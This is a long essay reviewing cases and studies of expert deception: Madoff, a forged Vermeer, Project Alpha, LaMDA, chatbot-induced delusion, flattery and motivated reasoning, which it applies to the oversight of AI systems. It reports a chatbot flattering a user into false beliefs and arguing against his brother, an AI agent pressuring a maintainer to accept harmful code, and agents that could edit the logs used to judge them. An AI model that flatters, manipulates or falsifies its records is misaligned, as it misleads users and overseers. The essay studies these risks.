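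The Forward's *The Jewish Roots of Madoff's Crime* describes early investors who met Madoff through business, not through family, neighbourhood or synagogue. The scheme therefore did not start through shared religion, at least among the richest clients. These investors became rich with him, and their success gave him credibility that he later used with others. This is close to the WinCapita pattern, where people were persuaded largely by a member's profits.

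Professional investors supplied much of the money invested with Madoff. *Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Due Diligence*, an investor's file later submitted to a court by the trustee recovering money for the victims, puts the amount in Madoff's main strategy at about $14 billion, half of it from funds of funds and other professional allocators and most of the rest from institutions. (Due diligence is the checking investors do before they commit money.) Fairfield Greenwich, the largest of the "feeder funds" that passed clients' money to Madoff, reportedly had over $7.5 billion with him. *Madoff fraud puts focus on fund due diligence*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reports that the investment company Man Group had $360 million in funds that Madoff's firm advised.

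Others looked at the same firm and stayed away, some as early as the late 1990s, according to *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*, also in *Risk*. The best-documented sceptics looked for evidence Madoff did not control. He claimed to trade $8–10 billion in options, so one hedge fund manager asked some of the largest brokers whether they had seen such trades. Hedgeweek reports that they had not. Other investors objected that Madoff held the assets, did the trading and kept the records himself, so no outside party would notice if the assets did not exist.

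Aksia, a firm that advises investors on hedge funds, went furthest in checking Madoff. *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns* (McElhaney, 2021) describes how Aksia's staff met several of his former traders and learned that the trading business was barely profitable. Aksia persuaded Madoff to mail it a balance sheet. It also hired a private investigator, who watched the auditor's office for three weeks and found one active accountant. The other partner was 78 and lived in Florida. In August 2007 Aksia warned its clients that the fund was probably, in effect, unaudited.

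Even Aksia's report listed fraud as only one of four possibilities, and it raised the objection that Madoff would have had to fool so many people for so long, presumably including the SEC. Many of those people were relying on one another in the same way. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a law firm's account of the official inquiry, notes that some investors were reassured that the SEC had examined him.

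The people who invested with Madoff may not have been more trusting than those who declined. He charged no management fee, so feeder funds could charge their own, which gave them good reason not to investigate him closely. InvestmentNews' *Whistleblower faults Madoff feeder fund* reported that Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager who spent years trying to alert the SEC, told Congress that Fairfield Greenwich did not ask the questions one would expect. An expert report for the Madoff Trustee argues that the firm used its due diligence as a marketing tool. The trustee's *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that the private wealth unit of the Swiss bank UBS put Madoff on a "non-approved" list while other parts of the bank helped to operate funds that invested with him. If these claims by one side in a lawsuit are right, two groups within one bank reached opposite conclusions, and a difference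 in business interests explains that at least as well as a difference in skill.

Hindsight also colours some of the accounts given by those who declined. It could not have shaped Aksia's report or the hedge fund manager's complaint, which date from before the collapse. The dealers who told reporters in December 2008 that they had always had doubts are less reliable witnesses. Nobody has counted the honest managers whom the same sceptics turned down, so the records can't show how often the sceptics' methods raised false alarms.

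The SEC had legal powers that Aksia lacked but did worse. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. Staff did not verify his trades with an independent third party in any of them. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, the clearing house that would have held the shares, but they got them from Madoff. A later team drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long. Another team asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said he had cleared there. The institution replied that there had been no activity, and nobody followed up.

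An overseer who judges an AI agent's work from logs the agent can edit is in the same position as the staff who accepted copies from Madoff. More expertise in reading the logs would not help her much.

### Distrust after the collapse

After the Madoff fraud, investors in areas with many victims appear to have withdrawn money from investment advisers rather than checking them more carefully. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) mapped about 10,000 victims by address and compared advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients did not, before and after the fraud was exposed in December 2008. For each standard deviation increase in victims per head in the clients' area, an adviser's assets fell by an extra 4.9%. Advisers with clients in the more affected areas were over 40% more likely to close. Bank branches in postcodes with more victims took in about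 4% more deposits.

Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew about $363 billion because of the fraud, and the victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of that. The withdrawals were concentrated where the Jewish population was large, and the effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles, which suggests that people were reacting to what had happened to those they knew. The financial crisis was under way at the same time, but the results held when the researchers compared areas matched on wealth, age and religion, and the effect did not appear before the fraud came to light.

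Almost all of these advisers had nothing to do with Madoff. Those who also offered financial planning lost less money, which Gurun and colleagues attribute to the trust built by personal contact. But a client learns very little from that contact about whether the assets exist. Investors seem to have learned from the fraud to trust fewer people and to stay with those they already felt close to. Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues (2023) found in *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* that the WinCapita investors similarly shied away from investments that other people managed for them. A safety team that had been fooled once might likewise reject good work for a time without getting any better at spotting bad work.

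### Auditors, investors and regulators

Unlike most fraud victims, auditors check claims for a living. In China, individual auditors sign their reports by name, so researchers can look up where they studied. Guan, Su, Wu and Yang did this in a 2016 paper on school ties and audit outcomes. Auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to give the company a favourable opinion, especially if it was in financial distress. Companies with these ties were also more likely to correct their profits downwards later, which suggests that the auditors were lenient, rather than that they had good private reasons for confidence in the executives.

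The evidence on venture capital concerns partners rather than checkers, but its effect sizes are clearer. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan found in *The Cost of Friendship* (2016) that American venture capitalists were more likely to invest alongside people of the same ethnicity, education or career background, and that these investments did worse. In a 2018 article, Gompers and Silpa Kovvali reported that the rate of successful sales and stock market listings was 11.5% lower when partners had attended the same school and 26–32% lower when they shared an ethnicity. These are relative reductions, so a success rate of 20% would fall to about 18% with a shared school and about 14% with a shared ethnicity. The researchers attributed most of the difference to poor decisions after the investment. However, the partners weren't assigned at random, and people may turn to old classmates for deals that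 nobody else wants.

Ties can also improve judgement. In *Sell-Side School Ties* (2010), Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy found that when stock analysts had attended the same university as a senior officer of a company they covered, their recommendations on that company outperformed their other recommendations by up to 6.6 percentage points a year. The advantage almost vanished after a new American rule in 2000 stopped companies from giving information to selected analysts first, so the analysts had apparently been getting true information through their friends. A reviewer who trained with the developers of a system may likewise know where its weak points are, but she may also find it harder to write that the system isn't ready.

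In a 2014 chapter on what he calls cultural capture, the law professor James Kwak argues that regulators can be won over without bribes or job offers. He says they lean towards the views of people they see as belonging to their own group (identity), people they see as more successful or intelligent (status), and people they know socially (relationships). He thinks this helps to explain why American financial regulators accepted so much of the banks' outlook before the 2008 crisis. Cultural capture should matter most where the issues are technical and the public interest is hard to determine, as is generally the case in decisions about releasing an AI model.

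Kwak's argument is plausible but hard to test, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. A regulator may agree with a bank because its argument is good, or because she studied the same economics as the bankers, without caring what they think of her. The Madoff case is a poor example of Kwak's argument, even though Madoff sat on SEC advisory committees. Kotz's inquiry set out to consider whether Madoff's reputation and social ties had affected the agency's decisions. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that Kotz found no improper connection between Madoff and SEC officials. Staff may still have deferred to a famous man, but their inexperience and narrowly planned examinations are enough to explain much of the failure.

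### FTX and effective altruism

People still disagree about whether the collapse of FTX was a case of affinity fraud. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He was among the best-known members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of the AI safety field comes from that movement, and his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, paid for AI safety research among other things.

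On one reading, effective altruists relied on shared values instead of scrutinizing Bankman-Fried. He recruited early colleagues at his trading firm, Alameda Research, through the effective altruism movement. Several left in 2018 after a dispute over how he ran the firm, and *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned prominent effective altruists about him. Leading figures nevertheless kept working with him and let him benefit from their reputations. People find it hard to suspect someone who presents himself as giving everything away for reasons they share.

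The other reading is that Sam Bankman-Fried fooled everybody. The venture capital firm Sequoia, Singapore's state investor Temasek and a large Canadian teachers' pension fund all invested in FTX, which didn't require sharing his ethics. They also had far more reason to inspect the accounts than charities that received grants, since charities don't normally audit their donors. The 2018 warnings were reportedly about his honesty and management, and came well before FTX's customers lost their deposits.

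The investors' failure shows that ordinary due diligence could miss the fraud, so the first reading depends mostly on those warnings. No comparable case shows whether the same people would have acted on similar complaints about a donor from outside the movement.

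## Case histories of experts deceived in their own field

Many of the professionals who put money with Madoff never looked closely at his trades. Experts can also be wrong about something they have examined at length. Individual cases show in detail how a deception fitted what the expert already believed and how it ended. They don't show how often such deceptions succeed, and they can make experts look worse than other people, because a deceived expert makes a better story than a cautious one.

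Suppose con artists approach 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices, and fool 10 of the experts and 30 of the novices. If journalists write about half of the deceived experts but only one in thirty of the deceived novices, readers will hear of five experts and one novice, and of none of the 990 experts who weren't fooled. Experts will seem five times as easy to fool as novices, when in fact they are a third as easy.

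### Abraham Bredius and the forged Vermeer

In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate showed the art historian Abraham Bredius a large painting of Christ at supper in Emmaus. Bredius was in his eighties and had once run the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague. According to Essential Vermeer, his opinion carried such weight that people in the art world called him "the Pope". He had good reason to trust his eye. ArtBabble's *Van Meegerens Fake Vermeers* traces his authority on Vermeer to two discoveries, one of them a picture he found at an 1889 auction, on sale under another artist's name.

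Bredius believed that Italian painting had influenced Vermeer, and other scholars had long suspected that Vermeer had visited Italy. The Emmaus painting, which borrowed its composition from Caravaggio, seemed to confirm this. It was by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who resented the critics for dismissing him and despised Bredius in particular. Van Meegeren had chosen an early religious subject, so nobody could compare the painting directly with the domestic interiors for which Vermeer is famous.

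In the *Burlington Magazine*, Bredius called the picture "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer", and added that he didn't need the signature to convince him. Someone without his theory might have counted the differences against the painting. The forgery then became evidence for the theory. When it first went on show, Time magazine reported that its resemblance to a Caravaggio was strong evidence that Vermeer had studied in Italy.

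The theory may have mattered less than the story suggests. In 1932 Bredius had published his opinion of two other supposed Vermeers. He rejected a landscape as a fake but praised a picture of a man and woman at a spinet, which Essential Vermeer lists among van Meegeren's known forgeries. He accepted that picture even though it had no biblical subject to support his ideas about Italy. Two Dutch museum directors also wanted the Emmaus painting and competed for it. Dirk Hannema of the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam won, for 520,000 guilders. Hannema had been Bredius's pupil, so his enthusiasm was hardly independent. Bredius himself contributed to the purchase, which suggests he was sincere.

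Few people objected publicly. The Rijksmuseum had paid 1.3 million guilders for one of van Meegeren's later "Vermeers". CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* describes the diary of Willy Auping, a curator at another Dutch museum, who thought it absurd that anyone could attribute the painting to Vermeer. The diary came to light only decades later.

The deception ended because van Meegeren confessed, not because an expert detected it. In 1945 the authorities arrested him for selling a supposed Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. Collaboration could carry the death penalty, so he confessed to forgery and painted another "Vermeer" under guard to prove it. Chemists then found a twentieth-century resin in his paint. Laboratory tests in the 1930s had reportedly supported the attribution, but van Meegeren knew roughly which tests his picture would face and had spent years working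 out how to make new paint behave like old paint. More recent analysis, which he could not have prepared for, also found pigments that painters did not have until the nineteenth century.

### Project Alpha

The physicist Peter Phillips ran the McDonnell Laboratory for Psychical Research, a new American laboratory that tested people for paranormal abilities. In the late 1970s James Randi, a magician known for exposing supposed psychics, wrote to the laboratory suggesting how to run its tests. Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, two teenage magicians secretly working with Randi, also wrote to volunteer as subjects. Between 1979 and 1982 they used simple magic tricks to produce far better results than any other subject.

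The laboratory hoped to find gifted subjects, and word soon began to leak out that it had found two. It is less clear what Phillips believed about himself. The staff's scientific training probably helped less than they expected, because physicists learn to deal with faulty instruments but rarely with subjects who cheat. Like investors who understood bonds but not the methods of fraudsters, the staff had real knowledge that did not cover the trick.

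Randi was the obvious skeptic to consult, and the laboratory had his suggestions from the start. But it had some reason to be wary of him, since he opposed the whole field and was in fact deceiving its staff at the time.

When Phillips heard rumours that Shaw and Edwards were connected to Randi, he tightened the controls, and their results fell sharply. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in 1983. This case is the closest to an experiment in these histories, because the same researchers tested the same two people before and after the controls changed. The staff hadn't become better judges of conjuring, so the tighter controls presumably caused most of the drop, though Shaw and Edwards may also have taken fewer risks once people suspected them.

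Randi also chose the laboratory, and he wanted to prove a point about psychical research. If Phillips had caught the two conjurors in the first month, few people would have heard of Project Alpha.

### Hackers posing as fellow researchers

Security researchers are valuable targets because they often find software flaws before anyone else knows about them. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) announced that Google's Threat Analysis Group had found hackers approaching researchers at several companies. Google attributed the campaign to a group backed by the North Korean government. *Google sees new trick in renewed North Korea cyber attacks* (Crothers, 2021) reported that the hackers posed as researchers, with a blog and videos of what they claimed were their own discoveries. They succeeded in several cases, and *Google Warning* (Vumetric, 2021) quotes Google as saying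 that researchers' systems were compromised after they visited the blog.

The hackers chose their victims for their expertise and appealed to their professional identity, but there is little sign that the approach relied on vanity. Security researchers routinely read colleagues' blogs and learn from strangers' work as part of their job. The hackers also used software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, so a researcher who was sceptical of the claimed discoveries could have her computer hacked by visiting the blog to check them.

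This makes the campaign good evidence that manipulators target experts, but poor evidence of how susceptible experts are. Google described the numbers and kinds of victims only in general terms, and researchers who ignored the approach are harder to count than those whose machines the hackers broke into.

Google's team exposed the campaign by tracking the hackers, and warned researchers to be careful with people they had not dealt with before. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a new campaign, probably by the same people, which again used at least one unfixed flaw. The hackers evidently still thought security researchers were worth targeting two and a half years after the public warning, although that does not show how many were deceived again.

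In the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept harmful code, and a bystander helped the maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) mentions a member of the public who became suspicious, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes a student who warned the maintainer.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

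In 2021 Google had Blake Lemoine test LaMDA, its system for building chatbots, for bias. He had studied language processing at university and invented an algorithm for reducing bias. He told Futurism in 2023 that his manager had recommended him when the safety team couldn't find that expertise elsewhere. By April 2022 he was trying to persuade Google executives that LaMDA was sentient.

His confidence on that question came from outside his technical work. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reports that he decided in his capacity as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and only then tried to run experiments to prove it. He was an ordained Christian mystic priest who had also studied the occult. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Nitasha Tiku, the reporter. He also had a reputation for moral seriousness, and Margaret Mitchell, who had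 helped lead Google's work on ethical AI, used to introduce him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience".

LaMDA's answers closely matched Lemoine's interests. He meditated, and LaMDA told him that it meditated too and wanted to study with the Dalai Lama. In Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), Lemoine said he had gone beyond his assigned questions to ask about religion out of personal interest. He recalled that LaMDA told him one day it had a soul, and that he wondered who he was to tell God where souls could be put. LaMDA also talked to him about its rights and its fear of being turned off, subjects likely to move someone who cared about doing the right thing.

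When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. After he showed her how to phrase her prompts, LaMDA's replies became much more fluent. Lemoine noticed the tailoring only when it produced an answer he disagreed with, but his explanation applies just as well to everything LaMDA had told him. If its answers depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, neither a yes nor a no was good evidence about whether it was sentient.

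Two senior Google staff examined Lemoine's evidence and rejected it. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had written that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent, but he did not reach Lemoine's conclusion. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive.

That last statement is the closest any of these cases comes to giving a rate. If "hundreds" means at least 200, no more than one person in 200 came forward with such a claim. However, Google was defending its product, and it could count only people who spoke up. Lemoine says a vice president laughed at him when he raised his claim, which probably discouraged others from speaking up. He may also have spent far longer than most in the kind of conversation that persuaded him.

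Google dismissed Blake Lemoine in July 2022. Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) reports that the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of breaking its data security policies. A year later, he still believed that AI systems could have feelings. He told Futurism that the system that had most impressed him was more advanced than anything the public had used, though he accepted that he might be projecting qualities onto these systems.

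Scientists have no agreed test for sentience, so no evidence could settle the matter as the resin in van Meegeren's paint had settled his case. Critics can be more confident that Lemoine's method was flawed than that his conclusion was false. He seems to have remained a useful tester in other ways. By his own account, he had warned Google that people in distress would turn to chatbots that could not respond well.

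### Allan Brooks and the second opinion

Allan Brooks's case is useful because he kept asking for second opinions, and most of them didn't help. He was a recruiter in Ontario who had never finished high school, so his case isn't direct evidence about experts. Milton (2026) tells the story in detail in *Man vs. Machine*. In May 2025 Brooks, who enjoyed science and had always felt capable of more, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Within 36 messages it was comparing his thoughts favourably with those of advanced thinkers in physics. It soon convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting banks and governments.

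ChatGPT's praise addressed Brooks's doubts as well as his hopes. When he objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks told it that he had always felt destined for something greater, and an update the month before had allowed it to use details from a user's earlier conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. Those figures cover only part of the exchange, and Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on Adler's work, but the messages survive, while Bredius left no comparable record.

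Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional, and it reassured him every time. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm encouraged him. He wrote to security agencies and cryptographers, but almost nobody answered, and the one expert who sent him puzzles to solve soon stopped replying. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT explained at length why his brother was wrong. The brother was right, and he didn't need to understand the mathematics because he was judging behaviour he could see for himself. Brooks responded by hiding his excitement from his brother.

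He then asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, leading questions. It replied that he would be a modern Einstein *if* the theory worked, and ChatGPT treated this as support. On 24 May he tried again, describing the discovery neutrally as a hypothetical case and asking how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. For half an hour Brooks copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that it had made the whole thing up.

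The neutral wording probably made much of the difference, since Brooks was asking the same company's chatbot about the same theory. But he had also recently contacted dozens of junior researchers about what he thought was a message from aliens, and their silence had begun to trouble him. Gemini may have ended a belief that was already weakening. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprinted *New York Times* report, reports 300 hours of conversation over 21 days and says that Brooks had no history of mental illness.

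A chatbot convinced Joe Alary, another Ontario man in Milton's article, that he was close to a unified theory of physics. He still believed it after a stay in a psychiatric ward, and he then hired programmers to build on his work. The useful check came when they found that he had been saving meaningless pseudo-code over the same file day after day.

Brooks was also fairly lucky in his choice of second chatbot. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later study in which Gemini was one of the chatbots that encouraged an invented user's delusions, while a newer version of ChatGPT discouraged them. Someone in Brooks's position might now get the warning from ChatGPT and the encouragement from Gemini.

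## Studies of professionals: confidence, ideology and flattery

Case histories mostly leave out the experts who saw through a deception. Surveys and experiments can include them, and researchers have used both to study misplaced confidence, political loyalty and enjoyment of praise. Many participants were students or members of the public, so the results often concern people who feel like experts but aren't. The main exception is research on doctors. Drug companies have tailored their marketing to individual doctors for decades. It works, though its measured effects are mostly modest, and many doctors think it works only on their colleagues.

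### Knowledge of things that don't exist

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, caught people overrating their knowledge by asking them about invented terms, and called the resulting false claims "overclaiming". The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes how 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which, including "annualized credit", were made up. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew. The same pattern appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography.

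Some people may give high ratings to everything, including themselves, which would produce this result without any effect of self-image. To rule that out, the team randomly assigned people to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz became more confident in their knowledge of geography than the others, and were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist. The easy quiz is unlikely to have made anyone worse at geography, so the change in self-image probably caused the false claims. In another experiment, the team warned 49 people that some of the terms would be fictitious, and the self-rated experts among them still overclaimed more.

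Similarly, an overseer who has just had a run of easy successes might let an unfamiliar method pass because she feels she must have seen it before. But the participants risked nothing by saying they had heard of a term, and a reviewer who has to sign her name to an approval has more reason to look the method up.

The same three psychologists later asked whether real knowledge has the opposite effect. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined the results of 17 studies and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed about it. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this finding. The protection was modest and was strongest among people who considered themselves experts. Knowledge and confidence therefore have opposite effects on overclaiming, as they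 may in investment fraud.

They also found that knowledgeable people judged the terms more automatically, while less knowledgeable people deliberated more and may have convinced themselves that they recognised invented terms. If so, telling a reviewer to think harder about whether she knows something could make her more likely to claim knowledge she lacks when she knows little about the subject.

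Research on false memories seems to contradict this. Neuroscience News' *Are You Sure?* describes a study in which people who knew more about a topic were almost twice as likely to remember related events that never happened. However, the researchers measured knowledge by counting how many real events each person remembered. Someone inclined to say they remember an event would score highly on both knowledge and false memories, so the comparison is weak evidence that knowledge itself causes false memories.

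The evidence that feeling like an expert closes people's minds is weaker. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) argue in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people who come to see themselves as experts become more dogmatic. They call this "earned dogmatism" and report six experiments that support it. When Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018, he found the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel like experts. This makes the effect a poor basis for predicting how experienced professionals will behave.

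### Bias in other people

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the *bias blind spot* in 2002. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding bias, so an overseer who admits she could be biased isn't necessarily safer than one who doesn't.

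Jeff Kukucka and colleagues looked for the bias blind spot in forensic examiners, whose errors can send people to prison. For *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), they surveyed 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries. About 71% agreed that bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, and 52% said so of their own specialism, but only 26% thought it influenced their own judgements. Many also believed that examiners could overcome bias by deciding to ignore it, and fewer than half supported blind testing, in which examiners don't see information that might sway them.

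These answers are less contradictory than they look. If a quarter of examiners were biased, bias would be a serious concern for the whole field, and the other three quarters would be right to say they were unaffected. The survey shows that examiners are confident they are immune to bias, but only a test of their judgement could show that they are wrong.

In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in a real case. They said the pair was the notorious false match from the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide. Five people are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the suggestion was unusually strong.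 Still, four examiners changed their minds about evidence they had already judged, and nobody had given them a reason based on the prints themselves.

### Political loyalty and a table of numbers

Someone who is good with numbers should be harder to mislead about data. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether that remains true when the data have political implications. They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, which is skill at reasoning with numbers, and then asked them to interpret the results of a fictional study. One version concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns:

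| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

Most people take one of two shortcuts. They notice that crime rose in more of the cities with a ban than it fell in (223 against 75), or that it rose in more cities with a ban than without one (223 against 107). Both shortcuts suggest that the ban increases crime. But there were more than twice as many cities with a ban, so the right comparison is between proportions:

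crime decreased with a ban: 75 / (223 + 75) ≈ 25%

crime decreased without a ban: 21 / (107 + 21) ≈ 16%

In one version of the data, cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made "crime increases" the right answer. Two more versions presented the same numbers as results for a skin cream that might help or worsen a rash.

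The task is hard, and 59% of people got it wrong. With the skin cream, more numerate people did much better, whatever their politics. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer was one that the person's political side would welcome. Kahan and colleagues estimated that partisans who would welcome the right answer were more accurate than those who would not, by 25 percentage points among people who scored three out of nine on the numeracy test and by 45 points among people who scored seven.

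Their explanation is that everyone begins with a shortcut, and people who like the answer it gives stop there. People who dislike the answer look for a mistake, but only the numerate ones can find it. A skilled reviewer could show the same bias, finding the flaws in a test result that contradicts her view of AI risk but accepting an equally flawed one that supports it. A manipulator who knew her views would then only need to produce a plausible-looking result that agreed with them.

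The original data gave fairly thin support to this account. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points (±16), and the top tenth of scorers included only about 110 people, roughly 14 for each combination of version and political side. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numeracy brought no meaningful advantage when the right answer was unwelcome, but their estimates of 3 points for conservatives (±16) and 11 points for liberals (±20) don't rule out a sizeable one.

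Most later attempts have failed to reproduce the finding. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent success, six failures and three mixed results before their own study. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, had replied that small, unrepresentative samples might explain some of the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They also preregistered the study, recording their plan before seeing the results.

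Their participants saw the same numbers applied to one of five political topics. People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, but a given increase in numeracy went with the same gain in accuracy, about 11 points, whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control, the pattern leaned the other way, with a welcome answer raising accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 among the more numerate half. About 470 people saw the gun question, fewer than in the original experiment, so that reversal could be chance, but the result for all five topics together is much firmer.

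Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, likewise found that people were more accurate when the correct answer was welcome to them, and that this advantage was about the same whatever their skill with numbers. In a Swedish experiment about refugees and crime, Therese Lind and colleagues found that more numerate people were less biased.

Kahan's idea may hold for people's opinions on the specific question, even if it fails for party loyalty. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans and found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. The positive result is less convincing because they preregistered the study only after collecting and analysing 429 responses. Stagnaro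 and colleagues also found no such pattern for prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer showed some participants the numbers as shaded lines instead of a table. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines, whether or not the topic was political, so much of the difficulty seems to come from comparing fractions.

Broader research is partly consistent with Kahan's view. In 2024 Mubashir Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans had judged whether news headlines were true. Better analytical thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were also more inclined than others to believe headlines that suited their politics. Reasoning skill seems to make people more accurate overall without removing their political bias.

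### Praise from computers and from colleagues

B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass showed in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997) that praise from a computer can please people who know it is empty. In their study, 41 participants played a guessing game with a computer, which then commented on their contributions. One group received praise they believed was sincere, another received similar praise after learning that it was unrelated to their performance, and a third received neutral comments. People who knew the praise was meaningless felt better, thought they had performed better and thought more highly of the computer than the neutral group did, and they responded much like the people who believed the praise.

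Fogg and Nass's experiment was small, with about 14 people in each group, and it measured feelings and opinions, not whether anyone accepted bad work from the computer. Their program was also far cruder than today's chatbots, which can praise the specific idea a user has just typed. Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles repeated the design with 158 Australian students in 2004. Only students with a lot of computing experience responded to the flattery. They tended to believe it, felt better for it and rated the computer's performance more highly. Their experience didn't protect them from flattery, though people can use computers often without understanding how a program produces its praise.

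In 1996 Randall Gordon combined 69 studies of *ingratiation*, which covers flattery, agreeing with someone's opinions and other ways of making oneself liked. Ingratiation reliably made people like the ingratiator more, but it did not always bring rewards. Flattery also worked better on subordinates than on superiors, who can more easily see what the flatterer wants. In 2003 Chad Higgins, Timothy Judge and Gerald Ferris similarly found a positive but modest link between ingratiation and success at work.

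Flattery works least well on someone of higher rank than the flatterer, as when an AI system flatters the person grading it. But these studies mostly concern human flatterers, whose motives people have had a lifetime to learn about. An overseer may not suspect that an AI system has a motive for flattering her.

In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Roos Vonk found that people who were flattered liked the flatterer more than onlookers did. Unlike an onlooker, the recipient has a reason to think the compliment is accurate. A colleague who reads the exchange afterwards may therefore judge it better than the reviewer who took part, even if she knows no more about the work.

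The study closest to the worry about overseers is *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), for which Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed the leaders of large and medium-sized American companies and compared their answers with the companies' performance. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement from fellow managers and directors rated their own strategic judgement more highly. When their company did badly, they were less likely to change its strategy, and poor performance was more likely to persist.

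Here flattery is associated with worse decisions, not just warmer feelings. But the researchers couldn't assign flatterers to companies at random. Overconfidence may cause the flattery, if an overconfident chief executive promotes people who agree with him and drives out those who don't. Failing to change strategy is also an error of omission that can last for years, while an overseer usually has to decide whether to approve a particular piece of work.

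### Doctors and drug promotion

Drug companies try to influence doctors, who have long training, professional pride and the power to approve a product on someone else's behalf. The companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices, buy meals, and pay for talks and travel. American companies must report most of these payments, and insurers record prescriptions, so researchers can link the two for hundreds of thousands of doctors.

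Doctors tend to believe that industry promotion affects other doctors more than themselves. Michael Steinman, Michael Shlipak and Stephen McPhee surveyed 105 trainee doctors for *Of Principles and Pens* (2001). While 61% said promotions and contact with the industry did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. As with the forensic examiners, any one of these doctors might be right that she is unaffected.

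In a 1992 study, James Orlowski and Leon Wateska tracked the use of two drugs at an American hospital after the manufacturers had flown some of its doctors to resorts for expenses-paid symposia. Most of the doctors had expected the trips to make no difference. Use of one drug rose from an average of 81 units to 272, and use of the other from 34 to 87. The figures cover the whole hospital, so they don't identify which doctors changed their prescribing, and the symposia may have given some of them good reasons to change it. But the increases were large enough to make the doctors' predictions look very doubtful.

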